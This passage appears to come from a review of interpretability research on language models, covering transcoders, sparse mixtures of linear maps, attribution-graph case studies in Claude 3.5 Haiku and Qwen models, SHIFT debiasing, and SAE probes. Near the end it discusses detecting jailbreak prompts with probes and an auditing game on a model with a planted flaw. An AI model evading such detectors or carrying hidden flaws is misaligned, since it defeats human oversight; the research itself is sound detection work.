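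They also briefly examined two open CLTs. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as tentative evidence that the connections across layers aren't faithful. But a CLT feature that correctly combines the work of several layers wouldn't resemble a single neuron either, so the correlation can't distinguish faithful connections from unfaithful ones.

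The main results cover non-chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They exclude mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their MLPs on each token and are now common among the largest open models. The number of neuron features also depends on the similarity threshold and the type of transcoder.

### Sparse mixtures of linear maps

Some researchers have responded by changing the basic unit of the substitute. A transcoder feature always writes the same direction, so it can represent a general operation only as a long list of special cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition features, for example, worked like entries in a lookup table. Olah distinguishes this kind of failure from unfaithfulness, because a lookup table may describe the mechanism correctly but in a needlessly complicated way.

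Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace each feature with a small linear map. Their substitute, called a MOLT, computes

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t·x − b_t) U_t V_t x.

The factor φ(e_t·x − b_t) works like a feature's activation and is zero for most t on any given input. When it isn't zero, the matrix U_t V_t transforms the whole input vector, so a single unit can rotate or copy many directions at once. The matrices have ranks from 32 to 512, and smaller ranks are more common. The sparsity penalty multiplies each activation by the size of its matrix.

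On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs had lower reconstruction error for the same number of active units than transcoders that took 1,024 times as much computation to train. In an 18-layer research model, the MOLTs' Jacobians also matched the MLP's substantially better than the transcoders' did. The transcoders' match seemed to get worse as they grew, while the MOLTs' match was more stable. A larger transcoder may therefore reconstruct a layer's output more accurately but follow the layer's mechanism less closely.

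Lindsey and colleagues attribute the better Jacobian match to rank. With ten active units, a transcoder's Jacobian can have a rank of at most ten, while a MOLT's can have a rank of 320 even if all ten transforms are of the smallest kind. This makes the better match less informative about the mechanism. In the absolute value example, a single transform could activate for p and copy the first three entries to the output. If its activation stayed about constant near p, both the output and the Jacobian would be right, even though the transform would be a special case for p that the original model lacks.

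The transforms are also harder to interpret than features. The texts on which a transform is active seem about as easy to understand as those for transcoder features, but what its matrix does only becomes clear in combination with the SAE features before and after it. Lindsey and colleagues label the connections in an attribution graph with the transforms that carry them. Some labels added little, such as a "France" transform that connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. Others were hard to make sense of, such as transforms that respond to the word "is". Lindsey and colleagues describe the method as unfinished.

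Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, developed a similar design at about the same time, the Mixture of Decoders (MxD). It keeps a dense hidden layer z of the same size as the original MLP's and combines many versions of the output matrix:

MxD(x) = Σ_n a_n W_nᵀ z, with W_n = D diag(c_n).

Only a few of the coefficients a_n are nonzero on a given token. All the versions, called experts, share the matrix D, and each rescales the entries of the output by its own vector c_n. If no entry of c_n is zero, W_n has the same rank as D. Sharing D also makes the design practical by reducing the number of parameters. For GPT-2 Small, 21,490 separate output matrices would need about 51 billion, while the shared version needs about 19 million.

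Oldfield and colleagues tested MxDs on four models with up to 3 billion parameters. At every sparsity level, replacing an MLP with an MxD raised the prediction loss less than replacing it with a transcoder or skip transcoder. On tests of whether single units detect known topics, MxDs did about as well as transcoders.

They present the lower loss as some evidence of faithfulness, but the loss measures only outputs, and they don't report a comparison of Jacobians. The design also makes it easier to match the original layer without explaining it. If one expert were always active at constant strength, the MxD would be an ordinary MLP and could copy the original exactly, with a dense hidden layer that is no easier to interpret than before. Training does produce a shared expert that applies a common transformation to the tokens, while the other active experts handle what is specific to each token.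 Part of the improvement may come from computation that the sparse units don't explain, as with the skip path in a skip transcoder.

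## Case studies of whole computations

In a real language model, the closest substitute for a toy model's known answer is a behaviour that researchers have already explained by another method. For example, when GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", it gives higher probability to two-digit numbers greater than 37, as the sentence requires. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien traced this partly to neurons in the MLP of layer 10, which suppress years before the start year and promote years after it.

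### Greater-than in GPT-2 Small

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* applied sparse features to the same behaviour in 2024. Starting from a single prompt, the researchers followed the largest attributions back from the output to transcoder features in layer 10, and from there through one attention head in layer 9 to earlier features.

Across the 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", the layer 10 features whose activations varied most received their strongest inputs through the head from first-layer features for two-digit numbers. The virtual weights also pointed to two-digit numbers. This is unlikely to be chance, because only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

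The graph showed where the start year enters and which features it reaches. To find out what those features do, the researchers plotted which start years activate each one and which end years it promotes. The most variable features respond to start years in a certain range and promote the years that follow. Each responds only to the start year, but a few of them together approximate a comparison.

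To test this account, the researchers replaced the layer's MLP with the transcoder and set all but the k most variable features to zero. They then measured how much more probability the model gave to later years than to earlier ones, and repeated the test with the MLP's own neurons. When fewer than 24 units were kept, the features did better than the neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, though the transcoder never recovered all of it.

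Performance dropped sharply when the researchers added the 24th feature. This feature promotes all years about equally, which they suggest might explain the drop. But an equal boost doesn't change the odds between one year and another, so the drop probably has another cause, such as the feature's effect on the last layer. They also plotted the results without this feature, which they knew to exclude only after seeing the drop.

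Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeats the analysis with a cross-layer transcoder and a graph for one start year, 1711. The researchers hand-picked features with clear interpretations from the most influential ones, then measured their direct effects on the output for about 100 start years. The most influential feature for the answer "18" suppresses end years up to about 12 and promotes later ones, which is right for 1711. But its effect hardly depends on the start year, so it promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature affects the output only for start years from 6 to 14, and promotes end years from about 10 to 30. Neither feature performs a general comparison, though both look like parts of one in the graph for 1711.

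It is also easy for researchers who know a behaviour in advance to find the mechanism they expect in a set of features. As a stronger test of interpretation, the 2024 transcoder study therefore included blind cases, in which the researchers worked out what a randomly chosen feature detects without reading any text that activates it. They could use attributions, virtual weights and de-embeddings, but they knew the tokens in each text only by their positions. For one feature in layer 8, the current token contributed through features for semicolons, and earlier tokens through features for an opening bracket, a surname and a year. The researchers guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in lists of citations. They then looked at the texts that activate it most and found citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

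### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Anthropic's case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku involve much larger graphs and more human judgement. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first identifies the state as Texas or has memorized the answer.

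The researchers labeled the graph's CLT features based on the texts that activate them and grouped similar features into supernodes. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capital cities. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit for "Austin". The researchers concluded that the model reaches the answer in two steps but also uses a shortcut.

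The researchers took the edges from the graph but chose the names and the boundaries between groups themselves, and they call their diagrams subjective simplifications. They fixed the names and groups before running any interventions, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

If the diagram is right, the two branches should respond separately to interventions. When the researchers set the "Dallas" features to a negative multiple of their original activations, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, while the "say a capital" features hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model's answers were no longer capitals.

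A more specific prediction is that changing the state should change the answer. The researchers made a second graph for the same question asked about Oakland, which gave them a group of "California" features. When they inhibited the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps with other places also worked, but some places that weren't US states required stronger activations. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into this circuit.

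Some of the agreement between graph and model is automatic. Because the interventions hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, effects on features before that layer must match the direct effects in the graph. Only effects on later features and on the output can contradict the graph, and the researchers give most weight to the output.

The swap is good evidence that the "Texas" features represent the state in a form that later layers can use to find its capital. A memorized link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not explain why "California" features lead to "Sacramento". But the experiment doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through "Texas" and how much through that link, because a strong enough activation of "California" could override both.

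### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues plotted the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku's features on all 10,000 two-digit addition problems, using numbers from 0 to 99. The plots describe exactly what each feature does in this domain. A "Texas" feature can't be checked as completely, because nobody can list every text on which it should be active. Its name is therefore always somewhat uncertain.

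Their graph for "calc: 36+59=" begins with features for the last digit of each number, its exact value and its approximate size. From there, three paths lead to the answer:

- The last digits activate a lookup-table feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which activates features for sums ending in 5.
- Features for numbers near 30 and near 59 give a rough estimate of the sum.
- A path of intermediate precision leads to features for sums near 92.

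The paths then combine to activate a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs "95". Almost no feature represents the full answer before the last layers.

The lookup-table features are there for a mathematical reason. Before the threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers separately has the score

h(a, b) = p(a) + q(b) + constant.

For any numbers a, b, c and d, it follows that

h(a, b) + h(c, d) = h(a, d) + h(c, b).

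Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The scores for these two inputs are then positive. They have the same total as the scores for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those must be positive too, and the feature would also respond to a sum that isn't 5. A feature for a single combination, such as 6 + 9, doesn't have this problem because it is an AND gate, like the "New York" neuron. Several such features can then activate a feature for the sum in the next step. The model's own neurons have the same limit, so the need for an intermediate step isn't specific to the CLT.

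The researchers again used interventions to test whether the paths are separate. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 mainly disrupted the last digit of the sum. Suppressing the features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers weakened the features for the approximate sum but not those for its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the lookup-table feature for 6 + 9, the model spread its probability over a range of about five numbers, as expected if it still represented the approximate sum but had lost the last digit.

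The addition case also shows that feature names can be unreliable. Before making the plots, Ameisen and colleagues tried to name these features from ordinary texts and made numerous mistakes. For example, they thought the feature for 6 + 9 was for any sum ending in 5, because a 5 often came next in the texts. An intervention may not reveal such a mistake, since suppressing either kind of feature would damage the last digit. The researchers also had trouble telling features for approximate sizes apart. They expect naming errors to be worse in areas such as refusals, where there is no complete set of problems to plot.

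The plots can't show that the features are units the model itself uses. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the transcoder features that matter most for addition are copies of single neurons.

### Planning a word before writing it

The Dallas and addition graphs explain the next token, but Lindsey and colleagues also found features for words that the model would write much later. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break between them. Suppressing both features and activating a "green" feature from another poem changed the predicted last word, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break.

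Hanna and Ameisen studied latent planning in April 2026, using five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They define latent planning by two causal conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin". This is backward planning only if the representation helps produce the next word, "is". It probably doesn't, because "is" fits any capital.

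The definition requires interventions because a representation can contain information that the model doesn't use. Hanna and Ameisen trained small networks, called probes, to predict from a model's activations which animal it would put in the next sentence of a story. The probes did fairly well on some models. But when the researchers replaced the activations at the prompt's last token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model wrote that animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

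The main tests use short words that have to agree with a later word. For example, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant".

| Task | Example of next word (planned word) | Prompts | Rarer form | Recall of the rarer form | Effect of intervening on planning features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | an (accountant) | 458 | "an", 105 prompts | above 0.8 at 14B | large for "an", almost none for "a" |
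| is/are | is (1 dog) | 360 | "is", 80 prompts | perfect from 8B | clear for "is" only |
| el/la (Spanish) | el (pulpo, "octopus") | 411 | "la", 188 prompts | never above 0.6 | little |

Recall is how often the model chooses a form when the prompt requires it. Overall accuracy would be misleading, since a model that always writes "a" would be right on 77% of the first task. The two smallest models did this. They could work out the answer, though, since on the second task they produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog", with the right number but the wrong verb.

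### From a graph to a rule

The researchers computed a graph for every prompt, using a transcoder with 163,840 features for each layer. They limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features and traced at most ten possible next tokens. For viewing, they pruned the graphs at the usual thresholds. In a typical graph for the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an", which raise the logit for "an".

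Hanna and Ameisen first found this pattern by reading and labelling a selection of graphs, as in the earlier case studies. They then turned their judgement into a rule and applied it to all the prompts. A feature counts as a planning feature if it is active on the last token of the prompt and either it directly promotes the planned word or its beginning, or the planned word appears in at least five of the ten texts that activate the feature most. The rule doesn't involve "a" or "an", so it doesn't build in the result that the interventions test.

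In the graphs, planning features carried more of the influence when a model correctly chose "an" than when it failed. Their share was small even then, probably because most of the influence comes from features that make an article more likely without favoring "a" or "an". For "a", the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction.

The researchers then set the planning features to zero on prompts that a model had answered correctly, and multiplied their activations by five on prompts it had got wrong. Zeroing the features lowered the probability of a correct "an", and amplifying them raised it considerably, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither made much difference to "a", which the models favour anyway. The researchers repeated both interventions on the same number of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing these occasionally did harm, but amplifying them didn't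 help, so the gain for "an" doesn't come just from stronger activations.

Most of the effect of planning features such as "accountant" passes through later features, as the graphs indicate. To test the simpler explanation that the "accountant" feature writes in a direction that happens to promote "an" directly, the researchers repeated the interventions while holding all other features constant. The effects were much weaker, and amplifying the planning features did harm as often as good. The researchers also considered whether the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, which would require no planning. They think this is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the same pattern appears.

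A small test on ten Chinese sentences extended the result to measure words, which come between a number and a noun and depend on the noun. Replacing one sentence's planning features with those of another made the smallest model switch to the other sentence's measure word in about 20% of cases, and the best result was 52%. Holding the other features constant roughly halved the effect. The replacements worked even though many of the graphs contained no features for specific measure words, so the transcoders may have missed an intermediate step in the model's computation.

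### Rhymes without much planning

The result for couplets differed from the one in Claude. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines written by a larger Qwen model and had the five models complete the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. They then made graphs for up to 100 successful rhymes per model.

In the larger models, little seemed to happen until the second line was almost finished. Features for "near the end of a line" then became active, and features for the required sound appeared at the same position. The graphs hold attention constant, so they couldn't show how information about the rhyme reached that position. The researchers suspected that the "near the end" features make certain heads attend to the end of the first line. Suppressing these features made the larger models rhyme less than 20% of the time on couplets they had originally rhymed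 correctly. Redirecting the attention of the five most affected heads also reduced rhyming, but by less. This experiment, which was separate from the graphs, gives some support for the attention step.

To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those from a different couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. If the models also planned backwards, the words they wrote under this intervention should lead up to the new rhyme better than the original words did. The researchers removed the last word of both versions and had the models finish each while steering them towards the new rhyme. The models produced the rhyme about equally often with either version, so the words written under the intervention had done little to prepare for it.

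Planning over shorter distances may be more common. Some graphs contained features for a specific word, such as "night", that were active just before a phrase like "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in unrelated stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that suited the word. But even in the largest model, only 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the word and adapted the text before it to fit. The "rabbit" example therefore doesn't show that other language models plan their rhymes.

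### How often a graph gives an explanation

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, though they say the number is hard to determine precisely. They describe their published examples as successes that prove certain mechanisms exist, but also as a biased sample shaped by what their tools can detect. For instance, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

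The estimate measures whether the researchers found the graphs satisfying, not whether the graphs were accurate. A graph with plausible feature names and a simple story can satisfy them and still be wrong. Others may be unsatisfying because error terms dominate them or because the important step happens in attention. The researchers also chose the prompts, so the figure doesn't carry over to ordinary use of the model.

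The researchers select a prompt, prune its graph, and then draw only the part that interests them. The Dallas diagram may be correct about the steps it includes and still omit most of what happened on that prompt. It also doesn't show that the model finds the capital in two steps for every other city. For a city that often appears in text next to its state capital, the shortcut directly from city to capital might be enough.

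Interventions protect against these problems only if they test the original model. Yang and colleagues traced circuits through Gemma 3 4B on images and text, and had human experts draw the circuits. They then changed features in a version of the model that had transcoders in place of its MLPs, and inspected the changes in output by eye. Such experiments show only whether a diagram describes the version with transcoders, so it may still be wrong about the original model.

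The latent-planning study comes closer to a systematic measurement, because it applies one rule to every prompt in a dataset, compares the results with random features and reports the task on which the method failed. But it doesn't estimate how many graphs give a satisfying explanation, and its rule can detect only one kind of mechanism. Failures are also hard to interpret. On the Spanish task, the researchers found few planning features, and those they found often responded to the English word. They suspect that the models are weaker in Spanish. For the number task, where features for 1 were more common than features for larger numbers, they say that the transcoders may have missed some. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues say that in the poems where they found no planned words, the model may not have planned, or the CLT may have had no feature for the word.

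## Practical tasks and comparison with simpler methods

One can also judge an explanation by what it lets people do. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argues that without measurable improvement on a useful real-world task, it is unclear whether researchers are getting better at understanding models. Such a test needs a simpler method as a baseline, since a much simpler method may work as well.

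### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used SAE features to repair a classifier that relied on gender to predict profession. They trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses in biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every label right from gender alone. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

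Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much deleting each SAE feature would change the classifier's log-probability for the correct label, using integrated gradients, and keep the features with large effects. This left 67 features.
2. Have a person decide whether each feature is relevant to the task, by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is absent. The researchers judged 55 features irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.
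3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If desired, train the classifier further on the same data.

None of these steps requires labelled examples that separate gender from profession, and the person doesn't need to know in advance that gender is the problem.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group | Female professors and male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 24.5% |
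| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 73.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 52.3% |
| Removing 55 features chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 84.2% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 93.6% |

Gender accuracy is the share of predictions that match the person's gender, counting "professor" as a match for men and "nurse" as a match for women, so it should be close to 50%. The last column can be calculated from the first two. If a is the accuracy on the two groups in the training data and b is the accuracy on the other two, profession accuracy is (a + b)/2 and gender accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2. Subtracting the second from the first and rearranging gives b = profession accuracy − gender accuracy + 0.5.

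By the same calculation, the original classifier was right on 99.3% of the male professors and female nurses. SHIFT lowered this to 92.5% but raised accuracy on female professors and male nurses from 24.5% to 84.5%. It also did better than the concept bottleneck, which classifies a text only by its similarity to a list of concepts. Two other comparison methods used labels from the balanced set to find the 55 features or neurons that most influenced gender accuracy. SHIFT matched the label-based choice of features overall and did better on the worst group, so the human judgements were at least as useful as labels in this test.

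Attribution made the second step possible by producing a shortlist, because nobody could read hundreds of thousands of features. But Marks and colleagues didn't compare it with a simpler way of making the shortlist, such as picking the features whose average activation differs most between the two classes. SHIFT uses only the total effect of each feature, so its success isn't evidence that the estimated connections between features are right.

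Later work found that a much simpler method, deleting gendered words from the biographies, also does well on this task. Marks acknowledged this in an online discussion and said it made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder cases, because the task was easier than he had expected. He still thinks the general idea is sound. He sees the achievement as removing a known bias without labelled data that isolates it, and is unsure whether interpretability is useful for discovering the bias in the first place. Word deletion works because a biography signals gender through particular words. A bias towards telling people what they want to hear, for example, has no such list of words, so cases like this would be a better test of SHIFT.

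### Circuits built from neurons

In the SHIFT experiment, the researchers abandoned the neuron version because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. However, they used "neuron" for any single entry of an attention output, an MLP output or the residual stream. Neurons in the usual sense are inside the MLP, where the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. This favors aligning concepts with single neurons during training, but that pressure is absent after the MLP's second matrix mixes them.

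The same choice affected their comparison of circuit sizes. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with neurons in the usual sense. Its neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than those built from entries of the MLP output, though still somewhat larger than those built from SAE features.

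Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by replacing integrated gradients with RelP, still with attention patterns and normalization divisors frozen. In Llama's gated MLPs, a neuron's output is g s(g) u, where g and u are linear functions of the MLP's input and s(g) is a number between 0 and 1. The ratio rule described earlier treats s(g) as a constant, which leaves a product of two variables, g and u. Multiplying each variable by its own gradient gives the full output, so the two attributions add up to double the output. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such product. For example, with g = 2 and u = 3, s(g) is 0.88 and the output is 5.28, and RelP attributes 2.64 to each of g and u.

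A neuron's score is then the usual attribution patching estimate, with the gradient of the logit difference taken in the linearized model. This takes one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients took ten in these experiments. Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types to select neurons, then tested the circuits in the original model on 40 new pairs. Circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness, and setting those neurons to their averages removed nearly all of the model's ability to choose the right verb form.

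The neurons did as well as the SAE features even though the SAE circuits had the advantage of being able to include whole error terms as single nodes, which strengthens the result. But the main comparison covers only one grammatical rule and one set of open SAEs, and better SAEs might give smaller circuits. Arora and colleagues report similar results with SAEs for two Gemma 2 models.

However, the researchers concede that a reasonably complete neuron circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections, they needed about 100,000 connections to keep faithfulness above 80%.

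They also repeated the state-capitals case study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions. For the question about Dallas, RelP picked out 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. They picked each group's constant from a range of −4 to 4, which makes it easier to find one that produces the expected effect. On most of the 50 questions, they could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital by changing a single "say a capital" neuron.

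### Do learned features isolate concepts better?

The best argument for learned features is that a small circuit is of limited use if its units mix unrelated concepts. In the Dallas circuit, for example, one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The mixing does little harm on this prompt, because nothing else in the text activates those neurons. But removing the first neuron to make the model ignore Dallas would probably also change its answers about Houston. SHIFT requires units that a person can recognize and delete without such side effects, so repeating it with ordinary MLP neurons would be a good test of this argument.

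*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) provides some indirect support. It uses transcoder features to describe what reasoning training changed in a language model. A language model judge classified more of these features than of the MLP's neurons as specific to reasoning or to a subject area. In a case study of the word "Wait", which often precedes a correction in the model's reasoning, the strongest contributions came from features that promote such words. But these features only have to describe the changes from reasoning training, while the neurons perform the MLP's entire computation, so one would expect the features to be more specialized. The judge also labels units by what they respond to, and a clearly labeled unit may play no part in the model's computation.

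Many influential transcoder features copy single neurons, so a feature and a neuron aren't always alternatives. Arora and colleagues recommend that researchers include an MLP neuron baseline whenever they propose a new kind of sparse dictionary. Neurons also need no extra training and leave no error term.

### Detecting faulty reasoning steps

SHIFT requires a person to interpret the features. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) instead gave a classifier summary statistics of attribution graphs to test whether the graphs differ between correct and incorrect steps in a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. They describe the method as a research tool that takes too much computation for everyday checking.

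Their model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a transcoder of 131,072 features in place of each MLP. It solved Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset. For the first two tasks, the researchers kept a step only if a larger Llama model and a program agreed on whether it was correct. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model alone. They also discarded everything after the first mistake in each solution, because a later step may follow correctly from the mistake and still be useless.

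For every step, they computed a graph at its last token, kept the nodes and edges that carried about 80% of the influence, and described the result with three groups of numbers:

- overall statistics, such as the number of active features and the uncertainty of the model's next prediction
- the activations and influence scores of the nodes, and their distribution over layers
- the shape of the graph, such as its density and the length of its paths

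A gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, then used these numbers to predict whether the step was wrong. The baselines used the model's output probabilities or its internal activations.

| Task | Steps | Wrong steps | AUROC, graphs | AUROC, best baseline | False alarms, graphs | False alarms, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.9 | 58.8 | 79.2% | 88.4% |
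| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.5 | 76.5 | 37.1% | 63.3% |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.2 | 62.6 | 79.6% | 86.3% |

AUROC is the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 50. The false-alarm columns show the share of correct steps that a method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

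The graphs did better than every baseline on all three tasks, and on arithmetic their advantage held for expressions with five, seven and ten operators. But mistakes are rare, so even the best result would produce many false alarms. About 120 of every 10,000 arithmetic steps are wrong, and catching 114 of them (95%) would also flag about 3,660 correct steps. On GSM8K, catching 95% of the mistakes would mean flagging about 81% of all steps.

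The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks. On GSM8K, it scored 57.0 after training on arithmetic, which was below the best baseline, and 44.4 after training on Boolean expressions, which was worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks scored 90.5 on arithmetic and 70.6 on GSM8K, about as good as the classifiers trained on those tasks alone, but its score on Boolean expressions dropped to 65.2. The classifier therefore seems to learn several separate signs of error rather than a general one.

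### How much do the linear connections contribute?

It is less clear that the method works because of the connections in the graph. When Zhao and colleagues left out the statistics on the graph's shape, the AUROC on arithmetic fell only from 92.5 to 90.9. Leaving out the node statistics instead lowered it to 88.3 and raised the false-alarm rate by 12 percentage points. Influence scores depend on the connections, but activations and counts of active features mostly don't. The researchers removed one group at a time, so they didn't test how well activations would do without a graph.

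A graph computed at the last token of the previous step, before the model has written any of the step being checked, gave an AUROC of 86.0 on arithmetic and 70.3 on GSM8K. On GSM8K, this was as good as the graph computed after the step. Part of the signal may therefore reflect how hard the step is, or what the model is about to write, rather than the computation that went wrong. Even the graph computed after the step explains the prediction that follows it, rather than the choice of the wrong number within it.

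The comparison with simple probes may also be too favourable to the graphs. A linear probe on the step's average activation scored between 53 and 56 on the three tasks. On two of them, it scored best when applied to the token embeddings, before the model has computed anything. Since linear probes detect many other properties well, a stronger probe might score closer to the graphs.

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct mistakes. On the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly found that 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained a highly active multiplication feature in the last layer. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another mistake by strengthening a feature. These examples show that the features can influence a wrong step.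 But suppressing a last-layer feature that promotes multiplication would make addition more likely whatever had caused the mistake, and two selected examples don't show how often such repairs succeed.

### SAE features as detectors

Two groups tested SAE features on detection more directly by comparing them with ordinary probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly on activations from Gemma 2 9B. They built each SAE probe by fitting a logistic regression to the features (up to 128) whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations.

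To imitate a practitioner's choice, the researchers picked whichever method did best on validation data and then measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered average test performance. Including them gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. In separate comparisons, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when test texts differed from training texts.

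The results also depend heavily on the baseline. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. This rose to 19.6% when the researchers gave the SAE probes each feature's maximum over the whole text but still limited the baselines to the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole text.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for detecting harmful requests. They trained on some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and tested on others. Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features could, and also worked on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about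 half of the gap.

The researchers had used SAE features to find and remove misleading formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. They point out that this may have helped the linear probes, which could otherwise have learned those differences. But they think they could probably have found them without SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers can also reveal flaws in datasets.

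### What the probe results mean for circuits

The scores are evidence about how well SAEs work as detectors. They don't test whether one feature causes another, or whether a linear approximation gives the right strength for that connection. Marks argues that they don't test the SAE's decomposition either, because even if an SAE found every concept in a model perfectly, a classifier limited to a few of those concepts might not work better on new kinds of text. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a complete and clean decomposition should have done better, and that the large gap suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts.

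Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction, not just a few features. These probes did significantly worse on new jailbreaks than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost relevant information. A circuit built on the SAE's features could assign this information only to error terms.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 where guessing would score 0.5. On French texts its score fell to 0.64, and it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Labeling this feature "living room" in a graph would be accurate for an English prompt but would suggest a more general mechanism than the feature supports.

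Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority after these results and other failures, including attempts to steer models and remove knowledge from them with SAEs. They also don't expect transcoders to transform interpretability soon. They still consider SAEs useful for exploring unexplained model behaviour, citing the work of Marks and colleagues as an example.

Simpler methods have also done well in model audits, a natural place for this kind of exploration. Marks reports that semantic search was a good baseline for SAE-based techniques in an auditing game, where researchers investigate a model with a planted flaw. Semantic search finds texts by meaning and requires no access to the model's activations. Marks takes this result mainly as a sign that researchers can understand training data without interpretability better than he had thought, so he expects interpretability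 to have an advantage on fewer tasks.
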